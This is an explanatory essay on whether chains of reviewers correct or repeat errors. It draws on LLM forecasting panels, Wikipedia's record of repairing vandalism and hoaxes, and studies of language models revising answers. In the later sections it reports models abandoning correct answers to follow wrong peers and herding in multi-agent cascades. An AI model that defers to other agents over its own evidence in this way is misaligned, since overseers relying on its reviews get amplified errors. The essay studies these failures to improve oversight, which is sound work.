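Only the groups of different models improved, and not by much. A fall from 0.501 to 0.481 is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The p-value of 0.017 is also above 0.0125, the usual threshold after correcting for four tests. Still, the difference between groups of different models and groups of copies is suggestive. With the same information, it is 0.04, or about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of groups as independent.

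Giving the models different information did not clearly change how much revision helped. The information did not improve even their independent forecasts, so, much like Dalkey's students, they had nothing useful to pool.

Li and colleagues tested panels whose members did have different evidence. All members of a panel were copies of the same model with the same instructions. Every member received the same half of the available documents, and the researchers divided the other half among them as private documents. Between rounds, members saw each other's arguments and any documents cited in them, including private ones, but not each other's probabilities.

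Their reason for dividing the documents is that models that read the same evidence tend to make the same errors. In their simplified model, a share ρ of each member's error comes from public documents and the rest from private ones. If both sources of error have the same variance and are independent, the correlation between two members' errors is

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²).

When all information is public, the correlation is 1 and averaging the forecasts achieves nothing. The correlation falls to 0.84 at ρ = 0.7 and to 0.5 at ρ = 0.5. Copies of one model may also misread different documents in the same way, which would reduce the benefit of averaging but not remove it.

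Compared with the best alternative, the panels reduced the Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) by 13.2% on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and by 17.6% on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. Most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared when every member received all the documents. Accuracy was about the same whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents were public, probably because the important private ones spread through the panel anyway. The benefit seems to depend on someone reading each private document before the rest of the panel has formed an opinion about it.

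On one of the Polymarket questions, members who had all read the same misleading document agreed on a forecast with a Brier score of 0.46, equivalent to missing the outcome by 0.68. When the researchers divided the evidence among the members, one member kept an independent reading and persuaded the others with a cited argument, and the score fell to 0.07, a miss of about 0.26.

The panels were still overconfident that events would happen, so Li and colleagues moved the panels' average forecasts towards 0.30. An average of 0.80, for example, became 0.55. They chose the size of this adjustment using the same Polymarket questions they reported results on, so the 13.2% is somewhat too favourable. They used the same adjustment on FutureX, so the result there is a fairer test.

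Models can also agree because they rely on the same outside source. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI forecasters on 104 football matches. All four chose the same most likely result in 92% of them, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. Four matching forecasts therefore provided little more evidence than the market odds alone. The eight matches on which the forecasters disagreed were all close to even in the market odds, so the disagreements gave no sign that one forecaster had found something the others had missed.

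### What to measure before people agree

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, such as how much AI would help criminals carry out a ransomware attack. Each panel had five members, all the same model but with different professional roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. To test accuracy, they had panels predict how well AI agents would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks with known results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average.

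This is good evidence that the models can make such estimates, but not that the Delphi procedure improves them, because the accuracy test used only one round. Lorenz and Fritz ran two rounds when they compared the panels with human experts, but those questions had no known answers, so they could measure only agreement with the experts. Experts can also disagree with each other. In one of the studies they reproduced, two panels of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same questions.

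The second round mostly removed differences between roles. In the ransomware study, members with different roles but the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after feedback. Members with the same role but different models were 4.8 points apart before feedback and 4.4 points apart after it. The feedback came from each model's own panel, so it could not bring the models closer together. A developer who ran only one of these panels would have seen its members nearly agree and missed the much larger differences between models.

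In the ransomware study, most panel members also made the same error. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and they pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five members in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. The researchers found the cause by reading the members' reasoning, and rewording the question fixed the problem. Another round of feedback would probably not have helped, because most of the panel had read the question the same way.

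Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between underlying models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final answers. A chain normally provides neither, because each reviewer sees the current estimate before judging and the chain keeps only one number. A developer could gauge how far to trust a settled estimate by asking a few reviewers based on different models for private judgments before the chain starts, and keeping those judgments even after everyone agrees.

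## Are errors found and kept out? The record of wiki editing

Wikipedia is the largest working example of sequential correction. Each editor of an article starts from the version the previous editor left, without first giving an independent judgment. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, found that articles on US politics averaged 1,924 revisions by 839 people. The longest chains in the laboratory studies modelled on wikis had twenty people.

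A wiki's average accuracy, the speed at which it removes errors, and the lasting influence of an article's first author on its tone need separate evidence. A wiki can be accurate on average but slow to remove some errors, and it can remove false statements quickly while the first author's influence on tone persists.

### The comparison with Britannica

In 2005, the journal Nature sent experts 50 pairs of articles on scientific subjects. Each pair had one article from Wikipedia and one from the website of Encyclopædia Britannica, and the experts did not know which was which. From the 42 usable reviews, the journal's staff counted 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. Each set of articles also had four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

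Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction from the journal in *Fatally Flawed* (2006). One expert had complained of omissions after seeing only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. The journal's staff had joined passages from two articles and sent them to another expert. Nobody had checked the experts' claims, and Britannica considered dozens of them wrong. It also objected to the statement that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, since Wikipedia had a third more errors by the journal's own count.

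Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that any mistakes by the experts should have affected both equally because the experts did not know which encyclopedia they were reading. This is a good answer to the complaint about mistaken criticisms but a weaker one to the complaint about excerpts, because cutting one encyclopedia's articles more often would make it appear to have more omissions.

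Britannica disputed fewer than half of the points against it. Even if all its objections were correct, and the experts had made no similar mistakes about Wikipedia, at least 62 errors would remain in Britannica, or about 1.5 per article. The sample was also small, and a single pair of articles, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, accounts for 11 of the 39 errors that separate the two totals. Wikipedia's science articles were probably somewhat less accurate than Britannica's in 2005.

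### Contradictions between articles

*At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) describes a more recent study that used an AI tool called CLAIRE to look for contradictions in English Wikipedia. The study estimates that at least 3.3% of the encyclopedia's facts, about 80 million, are inconsistent. If two articles give different birth dates for the same person, at least one is wrong, so a tool can detect the error without knowing the right date. But it cannot detect an error this way if every article repeats it.

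The headline of an opinion piece in The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2025) gives a figure that sounds much worse, with AI finding errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles. The two figures could easily both be right. If an article contains 70 facts and each has an independent 3.3% chance of being wrong, the article has a 90% chance of containing at least one error. The same arithmetic applies to long reports by AI systems. Developers should expect almost every such report to contain a mistake, so they may learn more by asking reviewers for separate estimates for its main claims than for one verdict on the whole report.

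### Most damage disappears quickly

In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) studied 58 million revisions from 2002 to 2006. They counted a version of an article as damaged if a later editor restored an earlier version and the editor's comment suggested the edit was a repair. They found 2.1 million incidents of damage, and used traffic data to estimate how many times people viewed each damaged version.

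| Estimated views before repair | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No more than about one | 42% |
| More than 100 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.75% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.06% |

Over the whole period, a reader had a 0.37% chance of seeing a damaged page. Incidents averaged about 90 views, far more than a typical incident received, because a few lasted very long. In the most viewed incident, someone deleted all the text of the article "Message". It stayed empty for 35 hours, and people opened it about 120,000 times in that period. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it.

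The repair rate depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. The average incident lasted 1.4 versions. If every editor who changed a damaged page had the same chance of repairing it, that chance would be about 1/1.4, or 71%. If every view counts as a review, only about one review in 90 led to a repair. Many editors change a damaged page because they have noticed the damage, while most readers leave it as it is. In an oversight chain, a developer assigns reviewers to an answer whether or not anyone has noticed an error, so 71% is too optimistic an estimate of their repair rate.

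Wikipedia also benefits more than a short chain does from quick repairs. About 5% of all versions were damaged, but only 0.37% of page views were of damaged versions. Damaged versions are replaced sooner than good ones, so a reader at a random moment seldom sees one. The final estimate from a chain that stops after a fixed number of turns is more like a version picked at random, because a mistake on the last turn remains even if somebody would have quickly corrected it. A developer could imitate Wikipedia by leaving an estimate open to challenge for a few days before using it.

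These figures mostly concern obvious damage. Three judges who classified a sample of incidents found nonsense in 53% and offensive material in 28%, but misinformation in only 20%. The method also misses errors that nobody noticed.

### Plausible falsehoods last longer

Some people have planted errors to measure how often they go unnoticed. *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (Route Fifty, 2006) reports that the professor Alexander Halavais inserted several obscure falsehoods into Wikipedia, such as the claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. He expected them to last for some time, but volunteers removed them all within three hours.

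Magnus (2008), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, found a much lower rate of correction. Magnus's raw data, in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 false claims about philosophers and what happened to each. Editors removed 15 within 48 hours, flagged another three, and left the other 18 alone. They removed a claim that Hegel, while drunk, had run naked through his house chanting the Lord's Prayer. Plausibility may explain why they left a claim that Leibniz wrote in a shorthand based on binary numbers, but not why they left a claim that the philosopher McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose.

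Editors found some of these errors without judging the claims themselves. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, explains that an editor who finds one bad change can look up what else the same user has changed. Magnus tried to make the planted claims hard to connect, but editors on patrol for vandalism still fixed 20–25% of them, and twice a single editor removed three in a row. Halavais's result may have been faster because finding one falsehood led volunteers to the rest.

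When a reviewer finds an error in an AI model's answer, the developer could use this method to search the model's other answers for similar errors. This could catch mistakes that reviewers would miss if they saw each answer separately.

Wikipedia seems to have improved little on this test. Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the experiment and found "surprisingly similar results". Gregory Kohs got even worse results in a less formal test. He reported that false information lasted for weeks or months in 63% of 30 articles, as quoted by Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*. The tests used different claims and left them in place for different lengths of time, so one can't combine their results into a single repair rate.

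### Errors that survive the first day

Wikipedia's volunteers check new articles soon after creation. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles about invented people, events or things and measured how long each lasted after this first check. Editors flagged 90% within an hour, but 1% survived for more than a year.

A hoax that got through the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One reason is that the first check removes the crude hoaxes and leaves the convincing ones. People may also trust an article more after it has stood for a while, as participants did with unchanged judgments in Fischer, Mayer and Kimmerle's experiments. Either effect would make the repair rate fall over time, so the earlier formula, which assumes a constant rate, would underestimate how many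 errors survive a long chain.

Having more readers does not guarantee that a hoax will be found. Kumar and colleagues found that long-lived hoaxes collected more views than short-lived hoaxes, and 24 of the long-lived ones had over 10,000. If each reader had the same chance of exposing a hoax, hoaxes would receive about the same number of views before discovery, whether they lasted a week or a year. Further review can even make a false article look more credible. Editors gave an article on the invented "Bicholim conflict" official "good article" status, which it kept for about five years.

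Some errors appear without anyone editing the article. A citation may be sound when an editor adds it and become misleading when the journal retracts the paper. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* puts the median time to correct such citations at 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences. An editor who checked the article before the retraction would have had no reason to object, and nothing prompts that editor to return. A developer could prevent this in a chain by recording the evidence behind each estimate and reopening the estimate if any of it changes.

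### Does the first version keep its influence?

Political slant provides some evidence on whether an article's first version has a lasting effect. Greenstein and Zhu matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with Britannica articles on the same topics. They measured slant by counting phrases that one party uses more than the other, such as "civil rights" for Democrats and "illegal immigration" for Republicans (Quartz, *Wikipedia's not as biased as you might think*). They defined bias as the size of the slant, regardless of direction.

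Wikipedia's articles were on average more biased than Britannica's and leaned more towards the Democrats. They were more than twice as long, though, and slightly less biased per word. Articles with more revisions were less biased. Quartz reported that the most revised quarter no longer differed from Britannica, but Greenstein and Zhu found that even the average number of revisions, 1,924, was not enough to remove the bias.

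Improvement slows as an article gets older. In Greenstein and Zhu's estimates, doubling the number of revisions reduces bias by 0.01, while doubling an article's length increases it by 0.02. An article that doubles in length therefore needs four times as many revisions to stay equally biased. For an average article, that means nearly 5,800 more revisions. This is partly because longer articles have more room for slanted phrases, but an open chain may still need a lot of work when editors keep adding material.

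Articles from Wikipedia's early years were still the most biased in 2012, when Greenstein and Zhu collected their data. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* describes the same researchers' earlier analysis of articles' first versions, which found a strong slant in articles created in 2002 and less in those created later. These results suggest that early text has a lasting influence, even after years of editing. They also show that the encyclopedia as a whole can become more neutral partly because new articles start out more neutral, which requires no correction of old ones.

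This evidence is indirect, because Greenstein and Zhu compared different articles at one time instead of following each article through its revisions. Editors who care about neutrality might choose to work on articles that were already fairly balanced. Editors may also find it harder to recognise a reduction in slant than the correction of a factual error, because they can look up a date but not the neutral way to describe a tax.

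### What does the correcting

A small group of editors does much of the work on Wikipedia. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that the most active 0.1% of editors, about 4,200 people, had written 44% of the words that readers saw. The most active editors are not necessarily experts. Nature surveyed more than 1,000 scientists who had published in the journal and found that few of them helped to update Wikipedia. The implicit weighting by expertise in sequential correction can only work if experts take a turn.

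Editors can put articles on a watchlist, which alerts them to changes, and a public page lists every recent edit. These tools help people find a new error while it is still easy to trace. Automatic programs, or bots, undo some obvious vandalism. The chance of seeing a damaged page rose roughly exponentially until bots became widespread in 2006, and then fell sharply. Priedhorsky and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the drop would last.

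Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can undo damage with a single command. But damage can persist when editors look only at the latest version, as it did in the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin. In October 2005, someone replaced its introduction with false text. The next day, another editor deleted the false text but did not restore the introduction. The page no longer contained anything obviously false, so editors could tell that something was missing only by checking its history. The article went through five more revisions before somebody fully repaired it the following February.

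Wikipedia also restricts who can edit. *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate* quotes a notice that barred unregistered and newly registered users from changing Wikipedia's article about itself because of recent vandalism. This lowers the spoil rate in the earlier arithmetic by excluding the people most likely to cause damage, but it also excludes new users who could have corrected errors.

Editors who disagree can discuss the article on its talk page instead of repeatedly overwriting each other's edits. Greenstein and Zhu mention a dispute over gun control in which neither side persuaded the other, but both agreed on how to state each point of view. A shared estimate is a single number, such as 0.80, so it can't present both positions the way an article can.

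### When citations go in a circle

Avieson's *Editors, sources and the go back button* attributes Wikipedia's success in blocking false health information during the COVID-19 pandemic partly to its reliance on credible sources. The next editor can check a claim against its citation, or remove it for lacking one without having to prove it false. One editor deleted a planted claim about Michel Foucault on those grounds and warned the user against adding material without a reliable source.

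This safeguard fails if the source took its information from Wikipedia. In March 2009, somebody entered 1991 as the year Casio introduced its F-91W watch; the correct year was 1989. Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents* records that the BBC, the Guardian and Bloomberg repeated the wrong date, and that it stayed in the article until watch enthusiasts helped correct it in June 2019. An editor who checked the date during those ten years could have found three respected news organisations that agreed with it. In another case, described by Input, a prankster credited a university friend, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the toaster.

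This is an example of redundancy neglect outside the laboratory. The error also became harder to remove as it spread, because each new report gave editors another source to cite. Two AI systems that learned a claim from the same page could mislead a reviewer in the same way, so the reviewer needs to trace the claim to its origin instead of counting the sources that repeat it.

### How far the analogy with AI oversight goes

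Reviewers of AI output may have nothing to check an answer against. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust articles with the usual Wikipedia formatting. A program that also used the creator's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject was right 86% of the time.

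AI systems usually write fluent, well-organised answers, so reviewers who judge by appearance will have the same difficulty. The experiment suggests giving reviewers access to sources and tools before adding more reviewers. It also suggests that a program with different information can review better than another person reading the same text.

Wikipedia's editors also choose what to work on. Someone who knows nothing about Casio watches never has to open the article on them, and this choice has some of the same effect as opting out in a laboratory chain. A developer who assigns reviewers to answers loses that advantage unless the reviewers can decline a task or pass it to someone who knows more. But assignment ensures that somebody looks at each answer, which Wikipedia cannot guarantee for an article such as "Message".

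Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated that having one person spend 30 seconds checking each of Wikipedia's 280,000 daily edits would take 28,000 volunteers five minutes a day. Few developers could call on that many volunteers, and an AI system's answer may take much longer than 30 seconds to check. On Wikipedia, it can also take years for someone with the right knowledge to correct an error, but a developer who has to accept or reject an answer today can use only the corrections made by then.

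Wikipedia's public edit history helps editors undo damage, trace a user's other changes and notice missing text. This conflicts with the earlier advice to hide an estimate's history from reviewers. A developer could have reviewers judge the estimate before they see its history, or give the history to a separate investigator who looks for suspicious patterns across many chains.

Wikipedia's rules also developed in response to its failures. In *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus recalls a talk by Jim Hendler that compared early worries about Wikipedia with current worries about generative AI. Hendler pointed out that people got used to Wikipedia's errors, but that its community also changed its culture and practices to address some of them. Magnus adds that a system like ChatGPT has no culture or practices in the same sense. A chain of AI reviewers would not develop watchlists or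 citation rules on its own, so its developers would have to study which errors get through and change the procedure.

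## Do language models repair or repeat each other's errors?

A chain of AI reviewers can correct errors only if language models can find mistakes in finished work. Early experiments suggested that they often could not, even in their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school arithmetic problems without giving it any new information. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183.

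Reitich infers from these totals that GPT-4 repaired at most nine answers, since it started with nine wrong, and spoiled between eight and 17 correct ones. In another version of the experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, and it repaired four of the nine. GPT-4 could evidently fix some mistakes once somebody had pointed them out, but it was poor at telling which of its answers needed fixing.

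### Newer models reviewing their own answers

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* repeated this kind of test on 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. The table shows some of the cases with full counts.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
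|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causes | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. Only the smaller model improved its score, because most of its first answers were wrong. Its first score is also very low for school arithmetic. If it had little room to show its working the first time, some of the improvement came from attempting the problem properly rather than from finding a mistake.

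The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Across 11 models, all five instructions tested on the reading task lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while more forceful requests to switch answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

A developer could try to predict when revision will help. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading task, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers selected by a program raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on the questions about causes, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the program eliminated that gain. These results are exploratory, since it's unclear whether the researchers kept the test questions fully separate from the data they used to tune each program.

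*Reflection or Re-Generation?* included the task that most resembles correcting a shared estimate. People and models guessed the rating from 1 to 10 that accompanied a film review, then had a chance to revise. Average squared error rose for all five models, by between 5% (Mistral Large) and 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), while it fell by 18% for people.

People had more room to improve, since their error started at 2.43 and the models' between 1.59 and 2.01. But the three best annotators started at 1.60, about level with the best model, and still improved to 1.21. The models' revised answers seemed to drift towards the ratings they would give by default. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same overall pattern. A model that revises a probability of 0.80 might likewise move it towards a typical value without having found an error.

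### When other models have already answered

Another model's answer might give a model new information, which revising its own answer does not. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested how 23 open-weight models respond to such answers. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after being told that other models had given a different answer. The researchers wrote the other models' answers themselves so that they could control whether those answers were right or wrong.

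| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers switched to one peer's wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Right answers switched to four peers' wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Wrong answers repaired after four peers gave the right one | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

Some of the right answers that the models abandoned were lucky guesses, which there is little reason to keep. But guessing does not explain every case. When four peers disagreed, the models gave up 14.7% of the MMLU answers and 34.4% of the GPQA answers that they had kept when only one peer disagreed.

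In these tests, the models followed right answers more readily than wrong ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four smaller models and six simulated peers. Making the peers unanimous instead of divided raised the spoil rate from 15.6% to 62.9% when they were wrong, but raised the repair rate only from 32.7% to 51.5% when they were right.

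The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was therefore clearly the most common, which raised the repair rate and lowered the spoil rate. This doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because three of the four models also spoiled more answers when their peers were unanimously wrong than they repaired when their peers were unanimously right.

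The average also combines very different models. Qwen2.5 7B nearly always went along with others, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B rarely did, with rates of 18.4% and 5.0%. Without testing a model, a developer can't tell whether it is easier to correct or to mislead.

### Herding among traders, lenders and music critics

In these experiments, the researchers chose the answers attributed to the other models. In a real chain, the models produce the earlier answers themselves, so an early error can influence every answer after it.

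In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset in turn. Each trader had a private signal about whether the asset's value was high or low and could see the earlier trades. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

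The models based 61–97% of their decisions on their private information, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their private information, they traded against the trend.

Hansen and Lee call decisions based on private information rational but acknowledge that such decisions are not always the most profitable. The models failed to use the information in earlier trades about other traders' signals. This is much the same mistake that the students made in Angrisani's experiment, where they gave their predecessors' evidence too little weight.

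In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) report almost the reverse. They had language models judge 5,760 invented loan applications in chains of four roles (regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate). One model played all four roles, and each role saw the application and everything the earlier roles had written. With small models, the roles agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors.

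Those figures are hard to interpret because Bajaj and colleagues do not define "error correction", and because four copies of one model that read the same application would often agree without influencing each other. Changing the order gives better evidence of influence. Across all 24 possible orders, Llama 3.1 70B approved between 71.5% and 93.2% of the same applications, with the lowest rates when the risk manager went first. Roles that judged independently would give the same verdicts in any order, so the later roles must have been following the earlier ones, at least on borderline applications.

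*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer chains. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and could see how often others had downloaded them. Here, agents with invented personalities saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In most of the simulated worlds, each of 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In a separate world, 1,440 agents chose without this information.

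When the counts were visible, the models' choices diverged from their independent choices much more than people's had. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure when the songs appeared in random order, and four times when the most recommended came first. In that second case, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

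People's choices also recovered, matching the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The models showed no consistent recovery, and their average change was close to zero when songs were listed by popularity. The comparison is approximate because people listened to real songs while the models read lyrics. Songs also have no "right" level of popularity, so the experiment shows that early choices persist but not that they were errors.

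Agents read the lyrics only of the songs they had picked, so the counts influenced both which evidence they examined and how they judged it. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear. A shared estimate could also influence what reviewers examine if they stop looking for flaws in programs that already have a score of 0.95.

### A text that improved along the chain

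*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Three models took turns writing about topics such as photosynthesis and black holes, and each saw all the earlier texts. The score for unsupported claims, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

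It is doubtful that the chain caused the improvement. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, as it would if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Perhaps Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than the other two models and would have scored just as well if it had written first.

The models improved the score partly by removing material. Of the changes that Jamshidi and colleagues traced between texts, 54.6% corrected or weakened an unsupported claim and 7.3% made one worse. Another 15.2% deleted a claim or damaged a sound one. A reviewer can make a text safer by deleting a doubtful sentence, but can't do this when revising a shared probability.

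### What explains the difference?

Errors also spread between models answering medical questions. *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite on clinical questions. When two other agents endorsed a wrong answer that the model had not given on its own, the model adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, and in 12 of those it gave up a right answer. When only one agent endorsed a wrong answer, the model adopted it in none of 20 cases. Twenty cases are too few to show that a single endorsement is harmless, since a true adoption rate of 10% would produce no adoptions in 20 cases about one time in eight.

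| Task | Models | What each model sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Four, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A private signal and earlier trades | Cascades in 0–9% of decisions |
| Loans | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B | The same application and earlier verdicts with reasons | Over 99.9% agreement |
| Songs | 13, including GPT-5 | The same list of songs and running counts | Four to nine times the human divergence |
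| General knowledge | 23 open-weight models | The same question and four matching wrong answers | 22.8% of right answers switched |
| Clinical questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | The same case and two matching wrong answers | Wrong answer adopted in 37.5% of cases |

The most obvious difference is that only the traders, who herded least, had information that nobody else had seen. In Galanis's prediction markets, where each model also held separate facts, a bad starting price usually had no detectable effect on the outcome.

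Hussain and Nielbo's results support the same conclusion. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models adopted their peers' wrong answers less often in subjects where they performed well, with a correlation of −0.92. They were most easily misled about numbers and dates, which they can recall but not work out. A model seems to keep its correct answer when it has a way to check it.

Still, nobody has shown that private evidence causes the difference, because trading also differs from the other tasks in several ways. For instance, buying an asset raises its price, which makes copying earlier buyers less attractive. Reviewers have no similar reason to avoid repeating a verdict of "secure" that ten others have already given.

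The models' use of private evidence also depended on how it was labelled. When Hansen and Lee labelled the good signal "red" and the bad one "green", against the usual associations, very few of the models' decisions matched their signals, so a reviewer can rely on its own evidence and still misread it.

Instructions have a large effect on how often models follow each other. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the models in the trading experiment followed others more often and did so when it was profitable, although they still had a bias against following. On 120 hard clinical questions, Gemini adopted its peers' wrong answer 64% of the time with no special instructions and 12% when the researchers presented the discussion as a critical review.

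Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this remedy only with peers who were wrong. Hussain and Nielbo tested instructions with both right and wrong peers, and every instruction that made models more likely to keep their own answers also made them less likely to accept good advice. The strongest one, which asked models to reflect before accepting an answer, helped them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU but cut the repair rate by 15.3 points. Even an instruction to decide on the merits and favour neither side produced this trade-off.

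Asking models to reason step by step before answering was the exception. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it raised the share of right answers that models kept when their peers were wrong from 70.7% to 77.9%, and the share of wrong answers that they corrected when their peers were right from 62.9% to 72.5%. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Reasoning helps when it gives the model its own evidence, which an instruction to stand firm can't provide.

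Confident wording had different effects in two studies. In the clinical study, Gemini adopted 42% of wrong answers stated confidently and 14% of those stated tentatively. Hussain and Nielbo found that four peers who stressed their certainty changed fewer answers on MMLU (18.6%) than four who simply stated their answers (22.8%). These results are compatible because a plain answer, which contains no hedge, may already be about as persuasive as wording can make it, and insisting on certainty may lead a model to treat the answer as less reliable.

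Hedges can also change meaning as they pass along a chain. In the loan experiment, a phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" led later risk managers to refuse 23% more applications than they did when the same facts were worded neutrally. Passing on a number with the test results that support it would avoid some of this distortion.

More capable models probably copy less, but this did not make their cascades reliably correct themselves. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between a model's size and how often it gave in to wrong peers, but more accurate models gave in less (a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU). Among the 13 models in the song experiment, those that scored higher on a general index of ability herded less, and GPT-5 herded at close to the human level when songs appeared in order of popularity. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at correcting each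 other, but they compared a few models from 2024 that differ in much more than size.

### How to measure shared errors

The usual measure of shared errors compares how often two models are both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If one model is wrong on a share e₁ of questions, another on a share e₂, and both on a share b, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

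A φ of 0 means the errors are unrelated. Suppose a reviewer working alone is wrong on 34 of 100 questions, and a group of peers that always agree with each other is wrong on 50. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 17 questions. If both are wrong on 24 instead, φ is 0.07/0.237, or about 0.30, which is less than the average of 0.39 in Kohli's panel.

Even this much overlap can determine whether seeing the peers' answers helps. The reviewer in the example has the accuracy that Hussain and Nielbo measured in mathematics and the physical sciences, so their repair rate of 62.9% and spoil rate of 29.3% apply. If the errors are unrelated, the peers are right on 17 of the 34 questions the reviewer gets wrong, and wrong on 33 of the 66 it gets right. The reviewer then repairs 10.7 answers on average and spoils 9.7.

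With the overlap, the peers are right on only 10 of the questions the reviewer got wrong, and wrong on 26 of those it got right. The reviewer corrects 6.3 wrong answers and changes 7.6 right ones to wrong, so a small gain becomes a small loss, even though the peers are right as often as before. If the reviewer reasons first, at the rates above, it still gains about 1.5 answers.

The formula does not account for whether two models that are both wrong give the same answer. If their answers differ, the developer can at least tell from the disagreement that there is an error. Developers should also measure φ on answers that the models gave separately, so that copying does not inflate it.

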